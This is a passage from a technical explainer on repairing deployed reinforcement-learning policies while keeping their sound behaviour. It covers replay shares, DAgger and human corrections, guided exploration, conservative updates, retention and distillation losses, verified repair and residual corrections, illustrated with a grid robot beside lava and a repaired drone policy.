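| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy worse than dataset | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 of the 63 settings and reversed in 3. In the other 15, either the prediction or the result was a tie, but not both. Always predicting a win for the policy would have been right in 27 settings, so comparing the two returns is informative. The comparison was least accurate when the returns were about equal, with two correct predictions out of eight, although most of the differences in that group were small.

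The prediction was much less accurate when Li and colleagues compared the policy and the dataset by their estimated values instead of actual returns. It was right in 51% of settings and reversed in 30%. ROAD uses value estimates for a different purpose, but this result is a reason to check its choices against actual returns.

The best method also depended on how much room for improvement the policy had. When the policy was better than its dataset, the warm-up beat the cautious penalty in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty kept the early drop smaller but limited later improvement, so it was better only when the policy was already close to optimal. When the policy was worse than its dataset, resetting the networks beat keeping them in 13 of 23 settings, despite a severe initial drop in performance. A developer repairing a deployed policy would rarely accept a reset, because it discards the behaviour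 the repair is meant to keep.

### When the new data come from an expert

In offline-to-online learning, a high share of new data speeds up the correction of overrated actions, because more of each batch shows how the policy's own recent choices turned out. In a repair, a high share of expert demonstrations slows this correction, because it leaves less room for that experience. If anything, the good result for a 90% new-data share in Yang and colleagues' comparison therefore favours including a large share of the policy's own recent play in a repair batch, and it doesn't justify filling 90% of the batch with demonstrations.

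Kalashnikov and colleagues' reason for a ramp is also weaker for a repair set. Their new data were scarce at first and became plentiful, whereas a repair set is usually complete before the first update. If it holds 2,000 records and the ramp ends with 16 of them in every batch, the learner then reuses each record every 125 updates. A ramp delays this heavy reuse but does not prevent it. A developer worried about memorisation would do better to collect more demonstrations or keep the expert share low throughout.

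With a repair set from the lava corner, Balanced Replay would favour the wrong old records. Corner cells make up all of the new data and 2% of the old data, so the density ratio for a corner cell is about 1 / 0.02 = 50. For a cell in the middle of the floor, the ratio is zero because no demonstration passes through it. The old part of each batch would be almost all corner moves, including the robot's own mistakes, and would leave out the records that show how to cross the floor. The developer could avoid this by estimating the ratio from fresh recordings of the robot's ordinary runs instead of from the demonstrations.

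ROAD's score has a similar fault when the old records are the deployed policy's own actions. Suppose the robot always takes the action with the highest value estimate. If it would repeat its recorded actions, the first difference in the score is zero. If it would now act differently, the difference is positive, because the new action has a higher estimate. The score therefore rewards a share that changes old behaviour, even where that behaviour was sound. Fixing this would require a different score, such as the success rate in tests of both the old failures and the old successes.

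The need to keep some old data probably carries over, since in both cases the old records can cover situations the new ones lack. The kitchen results suggest that even a small amount of old data may prevent a collapse. They do not show how much a repair needs, because Yang and colleagues measured the score on one task at a time and did not count the cases an agent had previously handled correctly but now got wrong.

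Li and colleagues' comparison of returns is also hard to apply. If the old data are the deployed policy's own play, they have the same average return as the policy, which puts the repair in the group where the predictions were least accurate. An average over whole runs also doesn't show where the policy is the better guide and where the expert is. The robot's existing policy is reliable in the middle of the floor, where the demonstrations contain nothing useful, but it is wrong beside the lava, where the expert is right.

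## Controlling what new experience is collected

The new-data share determines how often the learner uses existing records. A developer can also influence which records are collected by deciding who controls the robot, how far a new policy may depart from the old one, and where each run begins. These decisions can reduce the distribution shift between training and use, which the new-data share affects only indirectly.

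### The learner acts and the expert labels

A demonstration covers only the states that the expert reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planner, and Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a good distance, so its runs never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. More demonstrations did not help, because none of them included that situation.

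*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* introduces their remedy, DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. In the first round the expert acts, and a policy trains on the expert's states and actions.
2. In each later round, the expert and the current policy share control. Before every move, the expert acts with a probability β, and otherwise the policy acts. β falls from round to round, for example from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.
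3. The expert supplies the right action for every state in these runs, including the states where the policy was in control.
4. The new records join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The benefit comes from pairing the states the policy visits with the actions the expert would take there. Suppose a policy errs on 1% of moves in states that the expert visits. Because errors compound, it can make up to T² × 1% mistakes in a run of T moves. If the 1% applies instead to states that the policy itself visits, the expected number is only T × 1%. For the robot's twelve-move crossing, that is 0.12 mistakes per run instead of up to 1.44. DAgger moves training towards the lower figure by drawing more and more of its training states from the policy's own runs.

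To account for the damage mistakes do as well as their number, the cost guarantee multiplies the second figure by the most that one wrong move can cost if the expert takes over immediately. A wrong move beside the lava costs 98 (the difference between 47 and −51), and no expert can undo it. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person steering as the expert. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 records. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps. The DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15.

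The Mario experiment compared gradual and abrupt handovers. When β halved each round, Mario travelled 3,030 units on average, on stages about 4,250 units long. When the expert stopped acting after the first round, he travelled 2,980. The difference is under 2%. Ross and colleagues had also picked halving as the best of nine rates, which favours the gradual version. They suggest that occasional expert moves freed Mario when he was stuck, so the data contained fewer copies of the same situation. Learning was clearly slower when β fell by only a tenth each round, which left the expert still making 14% of the moves in the twentieth round.

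DAgger may help less when the expert sees only what the policy sees. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) applied DAgger to assigning patients to physicians and found that interaction with the expert helped mainly when the expert had full information about the future. With the other experts, a single set of demonstrations already generalised well. The Mario planner also knew more than its learner, since it could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. However, *DiscoDemo* (2026) reports that DAgger's corrections further improved a robot policy already trained on deliberately varied demonstrations.

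In a repair, a policy already exists, so the developer can skip the first round and let the robot drive from the start. However, labelling every state is wasteful, because a thousand crossings need about 12,000 labels and only 50 of those crossings end in the lava. Imitating the expert can also replace sound behaviour needlessly, when the expert prefers a different route that is just as short.

### Corrections while the robot works

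Frequent switching also makes it hard for a human expert to give useful corrections, because alternating between the policy's actions and the person's makes the system oscillate (*Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, 2026). A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person watch and decide when to take over. According to *OHP-RL* (2026), this reduces the expert's workload and concentrates the data in critical situations. But a long takeover can move the robot far from the states its own policy would reach, which brings back part of the problem that DAgger solves.

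A correction shows both what the person did and that they stepped in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes systems that use this information differently. Sirius imitates the corrections and weights each record according to how much people trust the robot, which it infers from takeovers. HIL-SERL stores corrections in two buffers, one with the demonstrations and one with the robot's own experience, and the learner draws from both. RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover begins and does not assume that the person's actions are nearly optimal.

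That negative reward gives a value learner evidence about wrong moves that it cannot get from demonstrations. If a person takes over whenever the robot turns east beside the lava, the estimated value of turning east there falls without the robot having to enter the lava.

*Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions and found that people step in when the robot stops making progress, and that their corrections are often not the best action. Its method treats corrections as useful but fallible, and it learned faster with less human effort in real and simulated tasks. *ROVE* (2026) likewise assumes that corrections to humanoid robots vary in quality. It cites earlier work in which a mismatch between the robot's posture and the person's controls caused a sudden jump when the person took over, and worse behaviour afterwards. Training a policy to imitate such recordings could teach the robot to make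 the same sudden movements.

Corrections still seem to be a better use of an expert's time than more demonstrations. A survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), describes clothes-folding experiments in which adding expert data helped less and less, while corrections made where the robot failed kept improving it. The form of the correction matters too. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) cites work in which the person brought the robot back to a familiar state and then completed the task, which taught the policy to retry.

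Some systems retrain during use. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), a person takes over when needed while training continues in the background. The robot receives an updated policy only between episodes, so the policy never changes halfway through a task. If an update makes the policy worse, the person is there to catch the failures. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses no further expert actions and improves a shared policy from the experience of 96 deployed robots.

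An expert can also correct the robot after it has acted. In *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023) deploy a fixed policy, collect a large batch of its experience, and only then ask a teacher what it would have done. The teacher never takes control, so the policy reached every recorded state on its own.

One version of their method imitates the teacher only where the value network rates the teacher's action at least as highly as the policy's own. This filter keeps a mediocre teacher from degrading good behaviour, but it relies on value estimates that may be wrong. Beside the lava, the robot's value network rates east above south, so the filter would discard the teacher's move south, the one correction the robot needs.

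### A guide that hands over earlier and earlier

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, by Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), an existing policy, the guide, makes the first *h* moves of each run, and a learner makes the rest. *h* starts at the full length of the run and gets smaller whenever the pair performs well enough, until the learner acts alone. The guide never changes, and it can be a trained network or a hand-written program.

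On the grid, the guide would drive the robot for the first eleven moves and leave the last one to the learner. Once the learner reliably reached the goal from there, it would control the last two moves, then the last three. At each stage, it would have to learn only one new move before reaching states it already knew.

This greatly reduces trial and error. Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million runs. If the guide makes the first 19 choices, the learner succeeds in half of its runs and soon learns the last one. Uchendu and colleagues prove more generally that, without a guide, the experience that simple random exploration needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a guide that visits the states the best policy would visit, it grows only polynomially, even if the guide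 chooses poor actions in those states.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in six mazes. The guide learned from previously recorded data, and the learner then trained for a million steps with implicit Q-learning (IQL). The table shows average scores over the six mazes.

| Old records | IQL alone | Guide hands over earlier and earlier | Guide hands over at a random point |
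|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 16.8 |
| 100,000 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 56.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 77.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |

The guide helped most with 100,000 records. With a million, its whole lead over IQL alone came from one maze, and gains and losses in the other five cancelled out. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, adding the guide lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5 when the full data was used.

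In a simulated grasping task with only 20 demonstrations, the success rate was 91% with a guide and 0% without one. With 20,000 demonstrations, the rates were 95% and 93%. A random handover point reached nearly the same final success rate as the gradual schedule, although learning was slower at first. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that the benefit may come mostly from the good states the guide reaches, and less from their order. In the mazes, the gradual schedule still scored 6 to 13 points higher than the random one with 10,000 or more records, so the order may matter there, though results varied widely between runs.

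Jump-Start RL protects performance during training better than it protects old behaviour. The guide takes most of the actions while the learner is weak, but the final policy is a different one and can fail in situations the guide handled. The method allows the learner to start as a copy of the guide, which would retain more of the old behaviour. Each time the handover moves earlier in the episode, the learner also starts from different states. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the method as a change in the distribution of starting states.

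*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, 2026) describes another method, which chooses between a working baseline policy and the learner at every step and relies on the baseline less and less. Under stated assumptions, the paper derives a lower bound on the probability that the final policy reaches its goal without the baseline.

### Small steps from the old policy to the new

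An older method gives a guarantee for every single update. Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced *conservative policy iteration* in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Instead of switching to a promising candidate policy, the agent mixes it with the old one:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate policy

At every move, the agent follows the candidate policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. This probability is different from the new-data share *a*, which is the fraction of the training batch that comes from new data.

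The guarantee uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much higher its value is than the average value of what the old policy would do in the same state. Let A be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, with later states weighted less by the discount factor γ. If the mixture visited the same states as the old policy, its performance would be

L = η_old + αA / (1 − γ)

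Here η_old is the old policy's expected discounted return. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the advantage over the whole run, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

The mixture doesn't visit quite the same states, so L can be too optimistic. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, restate Kakade and Langford's limit on the error in a simpler form:

η_new ≥ L − 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

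η_new is the mixture's true expected return. ε measures the candidate's most extreme effect in any one state: take its average advantage in each state, ignore the sign, and pick the largest. The penalty depends on α² because it takes one move by the candidate to bring the agent to an unfamiliar state, and another for the candidate's behaviour there to matter.

Suppose γ = 0.9, A = 0.1 and ε = 1. The predicted gain is α × 0.1 / 0.1 = α, and the penalty is 2 × 0.9 × α² / 0.01 = 180α². The guaranteed gain, α − 180α², is largest at α = 1/360, or about 0.003, where it is 1/720, or about 0.0014. Above α = 1/180, the formula guarantees no improvement. With the best α, only about 3% of the robot's twelve-move crossings would include at least one move by the candidate. Even if the average advantage stayed at 0.1, a guaranteed improvement of 1 would take 720 updates.

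Kakade and Langford's original bound is much tighter for large steps, but for the best small step it raises the guaranteed gain only from 0.00139 to 0.00142. They state that a two-state example can meet this bound exactly. The caution therefore reflects a worst case that can occur, although most repairs will be far from it.

Practical algorithms still limit how much the policy changes at each step, but they no longer guarantee improvement. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any two policies by replacing α with a measure of the difference between them, but noted that the steps recommended by the theory would be very small. Their algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average difference to a value the developer chooses. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) calculates that with γ = 0.99 the guarantee allows a policy's action probabilities to change by less than 0.25%, and that TRPO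 and PPO take steps at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement. Other work tries to keep a guarantee with neural networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports a method that maintained a lower bound on performance in classical control tasks and did at least as well as the methods it was compared with.

Mixing policies also has a practical drawback, because the agent sometimes follows the worse one. Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with SMILe, an imitation method that similarly builds up a mixture of policies. After 20 rounds, the kart trained with SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap, partly because the mixture occasionally made bad choices.

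The larger limitation for a repair is that the guarantee concerns average return, which can hide regressions. Small steps still make regressions easier to notice, because the developer can test the policy before much has changed.

### Starting runs where the policy fails

Kakade and Langford also proposed starting runs from a wider spread of states. Improving the policy in rarely visited states hardly changes the ordinary return, and a learner that always starts where the robot does gets little practice in states like the corner. A guide can bring the learner to such states, but in a simulator the developer can place it there directly.

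*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) controls what new experience is collected by changing where training runs start. Whenever an agent breaks a safety rule during training, the method marks out a small region around the state just before the violation, for example by allowing each sensor reading to vary by 0.05. It merges nearly identical regions so that one common kind of failure doesn't crowd out the others. The next run starts in one of these regions with probability ε and from an ordinary state otherwise, and ε falls steadily to a minimum during training.

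Marzari and colleagues prove that Schulman and colleagues' guarantee still holds with the mixed starting states. However, it now covers the average return over that mixture, so performance from ordinary starts could fall while this average rises.

They tested the method on top of two algorithms that raise the penalty for violations while the agent exceeds a limit. The table shows the percentage of training steps on which agents violated their limit, averaged over 50 runs.

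| Algorithm and starting states | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary starts | 57% | 33% | 44% | 46% |
| PPO, ε-retrain | 4% | 0% | 59% | 44% |
| TRPO, ordinary starts | 51% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| TRPO, ε-retrain | 25% | 0% | 79% | 56% |

On the two running robots, where the rule was a speed limit, violations fell sharply. By the end of training the ordinary agents also kept to the limit, and they earned more reward, perhaps because their violations had let them explore more. On the power grid, violations rose. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to restarting agents while the grid was unstable, though the restarted agents eventually managed the grid better than the ordinary ones. Such restarts are harmless in a simulator, but they rule the method out for learning on a live grid. Because the agents learned from scratch, the results don't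 show how much sound behaviour a trained policy would keep.

The testing-guided training of Eniser and colleagues also starts some runs at failures, and adjusts how often it does so. It finds faults by comparing the policy's scores on two situations, one an easier version of the other, such as the same grid with a lava cell removed. If the policy scores lower on the easier version in every repeated run, that version counts as a fault. The method repeats the tests after every 2% of training, and a state that fails repeatedly is more likely to become a starting point.

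The probability of starting a run at a fault is

p = c × (1 − Δ)

The constant c sets the highest possible probability and was 0.5 in most of the experiments. Δ measures how much returns swing. It is the average absolute difference between consecutive recent returns, after each is divided by the largest of them. Returns of 8, 10, 9 and 10 give differences of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.13 and p is 0.43. Returns of 2, 10, 3 and 10 give a Δ of 0.73 and a p of 0.13. The policy therefore starts at faults less often when its returns become erratic. But because Δ measures only swings, it is also near zero for a policy that has lost the ordinary task and scores badly every time. That policy would get the maximum number of fault starts when it needs the fewest.

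The probability p can also differ from the new-data share, because runs vary in length. If half of the robot's runs start beside the lava, three moves from the goal, and the other half take the usual twelve moves, the fault runs supply only a fifth of the records.

Eniser and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on six simulated tasks, with five runs of each, and counted the faults in policies that earned similar rewards.

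| Task | Effect on the number of faults |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | clearly fewer |
| Highway driving | clearly fewer |
| Dynamic Obstacle | slightly fewer |
| Go To Object | slightly fewer, mainly among the best policies |
| Intersection driving | fewer at some reward levels, more at another |
| Bipedal (a walking robot) | fewer at some reward levels, no clear change at others |

Policies with high rewards were slightly less common than under ordinary training, though every task still produced some.

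Eniser and colleagues suggest forgetting as one explanation for the weaker results. On a hard task such as Bipedal, where learning is already unstable, a policy that trains on faults quickly forgets how to do the task from its ordinary starting states. It then relearns the task from those states, loses its progress on the faults, and keeps alternating without improving. Go To Object has few faults, and the policy risked memorising them, so the researchers lowered c to 0.35.

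The forgetting explanation was not tested separately, but it fits the earlier parking experiment, since five of the six tasks used PPO, which has no replay buffer to slow forgetting. A training term that preserves the policy's ordinary behaviour might also slow forgetting.

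## Keeping behaviour fixed where no repair is needed

Replay protects old behaviour by keeping old records in the training batches. A *retention loss* does so more directly, with a training term that penalises changes to the policy's outputs in situations needing no repair. The developer collects states in which the policy behaves well and notes what the unrepaired policy does in each. Training then pulls the new policy towards those outputs while it learns the repairs:

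L = (1 − λ) × error on the repairs + λ × error on the policy's own outputs in sound states

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the new-data share *a* is 1 − λ. For a policy that gives each action a probability, the error is usually the cross-entropy, −log of the probability of the target action.

This works only if the developer separates sound states from faulty ones correctly. Suppose a cell beside the lava makes up 10% of the repair set, where the target is south, but also 2% of the retained states, where the target is the old policy's move east. A flexible network minimises the loss by giving south the probability

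p = 0.1(1 − λ) / (0.1(1 − λ) + 0.02λ)

With λ = 0.2, p is 95% and the repair succeeds despite the mistake. With λ = 0.9, p is 36%, so a robot that takes the more probable action still walks into the lava.

### A drone that tests its own repairs

Wu and colleagues use this loss in AeroRSI, which repairs their drone policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy flies 7,611 training routes in a simulator. The system picks 2,400 states that occurred one to 16 actions before a failure and looks for a better action in each. It tries up to four actions sampled from the policy and three from simple rules, such as climbing or steering around an obstacle. After each candidate action, the policy flies on past the point of the original failure. An action becomes a repair only if, in two separate attempts, the flight either continues safely and makes progress or lands successfully.

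The first round produced 837 repairs for training. Wu and colleagues set λ, retention's share of the loss, to 0.2 and used 1,990 retained states from early flight, the approach to the target and landing. Each repair therefore carried about 9.5 times the weight of a retained state. From the second round on, 30% of the repair weight went to the previous round's repairs, so the loss was 56% new repairs, 24% earlier repairs and 20% retention.

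The table shows results on 3,005 test routes. Peak altitude is the median over the test flights.

| Round | Success | Collisions | Ran out of time | Peak altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 46.4% | 38.6% | 1.2% | 10 m |
| 1 | 57.6% | 29.5% | 2.8% | 16 m |
| 2 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 29 m |
| 3 | 67.5% | 19.1% | 6.8% | 36 m |

When the same policy was flown twice, the outcome differed on about a quarter of the routes and the overall success rate differed by up to two points, so the gain in the third round could be due to chance.

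Testing the repairs accounts for much more of the improvement than retention does. When Wu and colleagues trained the original policy on untested rule-based actions, success rose only to 49.2%, compared with 61.6% for tested ones. The repairs-only policy described at the start, which had no retention, succeeded about as often as the first-round policy but turned more and had about 76 more collisions. A route-by-route test suggests that chance in the flights is unlikely to explain the difference, but the test doesn't cover chance in training.

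These flights cannot show how many regressions the repairs caused. The published test statistics imply that the first repaired policy failed on roughly 360 routes where the original had succeeded. But if a quarter of the outcomes change between two flights of the same policy, and half of those changes are from success to failure, about 375 routes would go from success to failure without any repair. Wu and colleagues would have to fly each route several times to separate regressions from chance.

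Replaying earlier repairs made no clear difference either: second-round success was 66.0% with replay and 65.7% without. The failed action is often only slightly worse than the repair and may be right in many other states, so Wu and colleagues raised the repair's probability without explicitly lowering the failed action's. This choice mattered more. They also tried preference optimisation, which trains the policy to favour the repair over the failed action. Used alone, without retention, it reduced success to 0.1%. Adding the ordinary repair loss brought success to 58.0%.

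AeroRSI takes its retention targets from the current policy in each round, not from the original one. This avoids pulling the policy back to outdated behaviour, but small changes can accumulate. Many repairs involve climbing over obstacles, and the drone flew higher after every round. Most of the improvement did not depend on flying higher. On 999 test routes, the final policy's lead over the original was 16.2 points without an altitude limit and 13.2 points with a limit of 15 metres above the start. Still, a developer who needs the drone to stay low would count the higher flight as damage.

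The retained states also came from successful flights by a different policy. AeroRSI labels them with the current policy's actions without testing whether those actions are good, so it may preserve some bad ones. Using states from the original policy's own successful flights instead gave a first-round success rate of 59.0%, a difference within the noise, so any harm was too small to detect.

### Which states to protect, and how

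In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) present a larger comparison of ways to protect old behaviour. They argue that further training often fails because the agent forgets skills it needs later in the same task. An agent that learns by acting practises the early part of the task first, and may lose the skills it started with before it reaches the later part.

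They tested four kinds of protection. Replay keeps old records permanently in the buffer. *Distillation* trains the new policy to match the old policy's action probabilities, either in stored states or in the states the agent currently visits. It penalises the divergence

D = Σ old(a | s) × log [old(a | s) / new(a | s)]

where the sum covers all the actions in state s. If the old policy moves east with a probability of 90% and the new one with 60%, and all other moves count as one alternative, D is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. It is zero when the two policies agree. Unlike a target that names only one action, this also preserves how strongly the old policy preferred it.

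The fourth method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the network's weights:

penalty = Σ F × (new weight − old weight)²

F is larger for weights that affect the old policy's outputs more strongly. In the earlier two-weight example, a matching penalty would penalise a change in *x* 1,000 times as heavily as an equal change in *y*, so the repair could still raise *y* almost freely.

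One experiment used NetHack, a video game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The original policy learned by imitating a rule-based program but rarely got beyond the first level. The table shows average scores over 1,000 games per training run, except for the original policy, whose score comes from earlier work.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Original policy, no further training | 5,218 |
| New network trained from scratch | 776 |
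| Further training without protection | 647 |
| Further training with the weight penalty | 3,976 |
| Further training with distillation on stored states | 7,610 |
| Further training with distillation on the agent's own states | 10,588 |

Further training without protection cut the original score by almost 90%. Both kinds of distillation prevented this loss and allowed the policy to improve. Replay was not an option because the learning algorithm has no replay buffer. Protection may not explain the whole difference, since Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off a term that encourages random actions whenever they used protection.

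The ranking changed when a simulated robot arm had to complete four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The original policy knew only the last two. Without protection, it forgot them while learning the first two and did no better than a network trained from scratch. With distillation on stored states, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts. Replay ranked second and the weight penalty third. Distillation on the agent's own states failed completely. During the first two jobs, it trained the agent to match the outputs of a policy that had never learned those jobs.

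Even in NetHack, distillation on the agent's own states did not preserve its skill at a puzzle level deeper in the dungeon, because the agent did not reach that level early in training. The stored states included the puzzle, so distillation on them preserved the skill during training. Stored states therefore look like the safer choice for a repair, since they can cover rare situations and the developer can leave out the lava corner. The set need not be large. With 100 stored states, the robot arm kept enough of its skills to make progress, though its performance on the known jobs dropped further at first.

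The two kinds of distillation in NetHack also differed in their schedules. The penalty on stored states stayed constant, while the penalty on the agent's own states was multiplied by 0.99998 at every training step, which halves it about every 35,000 steps. This decay resembles a ramp because the old policy loses influence gradually. The schedule, as well as the choice of states, may therefore have contributed to the higher score.

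Protecting old skills is unnecessary when ordinary training already exercises them. When Wołczyk and colleagues put the two tasks the robot arm already knew at the start of the sequence, it forgot nothing, and unprotected training did about as well as the protected versions. They also warn that protection can stop a poor policy from improving, and that the states worth protecting may be hard to identify.

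### The smallest change that makes a policy safe

Another way to repair a policy is to treat safety as a requirement and, among the policies that meet it, look for the one closest to the old policy. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* does this for a policy with a backup safety controller. The controller uses a model of the system to predict several steps ahead, and it takes over if the policy's next action would make a safety violation unavoidable.

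The simplest repair trains the policy on runs in which the controller stepped in where necessary. But the controller has no interest in performance, so a policy that copies it perfectly can still do the task badly. The paper proves a bound on the extra cost that can grow with the square of the run's length when interventions are frequent. It therefore defines a *minimally deviating* repair:

minimise the average of |new action − old action|², such that the safety controller never has to step in

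The method starts with the simple repair and records its safe runs. It then shifts each run towards what the original policy would have done, as far as the safety limits allow, and trains on the shifted runs. It repeats this until the deviation stops shrinking. The procedure needs at least an approximate model of the system, but not the original training data.

In one test, a car had to climb a hill and arrive below a speed limit. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. The simple repair took 89.3 steps and the minimal repair took 84.9. The minimal repair met the limit in every run.

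In the other test, a simulated car skidded on a patch of ice in a roundabout. Both repairs brought it back into its lane, but its speed fell to 2.4 metres per second with the simple repair and 5.2 with the minimal one. After the researchers removed the ice, the car with the simple repair still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly left the lane, although the original policy had handled that road well. The car with the minimal repair stayed in its lane. A repair should avoid this kind of regression, but the example comes from a single roundabout.

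Keeping a policy's weights close to their old values is a poor way to preserve its behaviour. In the two-weight example, raising *x* by 0.1 increases the old loss by 0.5, while raising *y* by 1 increases it by 0.05. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) makes the same point about walking aids, and its method minimises the original training loss while repairing one layer of the network.

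### What a strict guarantee costs

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, make preserving old behaviour a hard constraint. They divide the possible starting states into small regions and use a formal verifier to identify the regions from which the policy provably always succeeds. They then repair the failing regions one at a time by making small random changes to the network's weights. The search tests each change from 100 sampled starting points in each protected region and rejects it if any of them leads to failure. The objective also penalises changes more heavily as they bring protected runs closer to failing. At the end, the verifier checks every region again.

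The table compares this search with the same search without protection, on a car that must climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that must keep its distance from a pipe. A broken region is one that passed verification before the repair but not afterwards.

| Task and search | Failing regions before | Regions repaired | Verified regions broken | Failing regions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, unprotected | 523 | 189 | 29 | 363 |
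| Car, protected | 523 | 123 | 0 | 410 |
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 896 | 730 | 9 | 166 |
| Underwater vehicle, protected | 896 | 730 | 0 | 166 |

Protection had no downside on the underwater vehicle. On the car, it preserved 29 verified regions but left 66 others unrepaired, so the protected policy failed in more regions overall. The value of this trade-off depends on the use, and a developer who has already certified the 29 regions may well accept it.

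The search method mattered even more. When Lu and colleagues tried ordinary gradient steps under the same constraint, they repaired no failures on either task, because every step caused at least one protected starting point to fail. A strict constraint can therefore preserve every fault along with the behaviour that already works, even when a better policy exists.

For the car, 123 repairs should have left 400 of the original 523 failing regions, but the protected policy failed in 410. The ten additional failures must come from the 11 regions where the verifier could not prove success and sampling had found no failure. The search did not protect these regions.

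### Searching for counterexamples until none remain

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* tries to keep the policy's return high rather than keep the policy close to its old behaviour. A *counterexample* is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. The procedure searches for counterexamples, changes the policy to earn the highest return it can while staying safe when started from any counterexample found so far, and searches again. If a complete verifier does the searching and eventually finds no counterexamples, the policy is safe, but the loop may never end.

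Checking each small change to the policy by simulation would be slow, so the procedure trains a second network, the *safety critic*, to predict the lowest safety score on the rest of a run. On the grid, the score could be the distance to the nearest lava cell minus 1, which is negative only in the lava. If the robot beside the lava moves east into it, its scores are 0 and −1, and the critic should predict −1. If the robot moves away, the lowest score is 0. The repair adjusts the policy until the critic predicts at least 0 from every known counterexample.

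The critic can forget too. Once the policy moves south beside the lava, the critic trains on the new behaviour and may no longer rate moving east as dangerous. The policy can then return to its original weights, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the paper keeps the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training, which is a form of replay. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) describes a similar cycle in ordinary retraining, where the policy gains one safety property by losing another.

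The paper on safety critics reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often such cycles occur or how well the remedy works. Its constraint covers only known counterexamples, so it would not prevent regressions that the search misses, and a high average return can hide these.

### Freezing the old policy and adding a correction

The developer can also leave the old policy's weights untouched and train a small *residual* correction:

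new estimate = old estimate + correction

The correction starts at zero, so the repaired policy initially produces exactly the same outputs as the old one. If the developer switches the correction on only in the lava corner, every output elsewhere stays the same. Whole runs can still change, because a robot that now survives the corner can fail later in a cell it never used to reach.

Kresse and colleagues' logic-circuit repair works in this way, with patches that form a lightweight layer over the original controller. They note that a controller with many faults may need many patches. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) builds a box-shaped repair region for each new obstacle, and the size of the box affects how much computation is needed. Lu and colleagues point out that patching outputs also leaves the faults in the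 underlying network, which will repeat them if a developer reuses it without the patches.

Freezing part of a network gives no comparable guarantee. Wu and colleagues trained only one component of their drone's network and a small set of added weights, yet without the retention loss the drone still turned too often. The added weights affected its outputs in every state. Some methods avoid this by giving each task its own weights, but Wołczyk and colleagues note that most of these require knowing which task the agent is doing, and that a game like NetHack has no clear divisions between tasks.

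When the boundary of the faulty region is unclear, the developer can limit the size of the correction instead. Suppose the correction can change each of the robot's value estimates by at most 0.8. In the middle of the floor, the estimate for the right move is 2 higher than the estimate for the wrong one. The correction can narrow that gap by at most 1.6, so the robot's choice there stays the same. Beside the lava, the estimates of 48 for east and 47 for south can become 47.2 and 47.8, which repairs the fault. But if the estimate for east had been 50, the correction could lower it only to 49.2, and the robot would still walk into the lava.

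## Mixing old and new data when retraining language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next *token* (a word or part of one), and a run is a complete answer. The robot crosses the floor in twelve moves, choosing from four options each time, whereas a language model often chooses from more than 100,000 tokens and may need thousands of them for one answer. Developers *pretrain* the model on a large amount of general text, train it to follow instructions, and release it. Anyone who then *fine-tunes* it, for example to write Welsh or operate a new tool, faces the same problem as the developer who repairs the robot. All the model's abilities share the same weights, so training on the new examples can damage abilities that those examples don't use.

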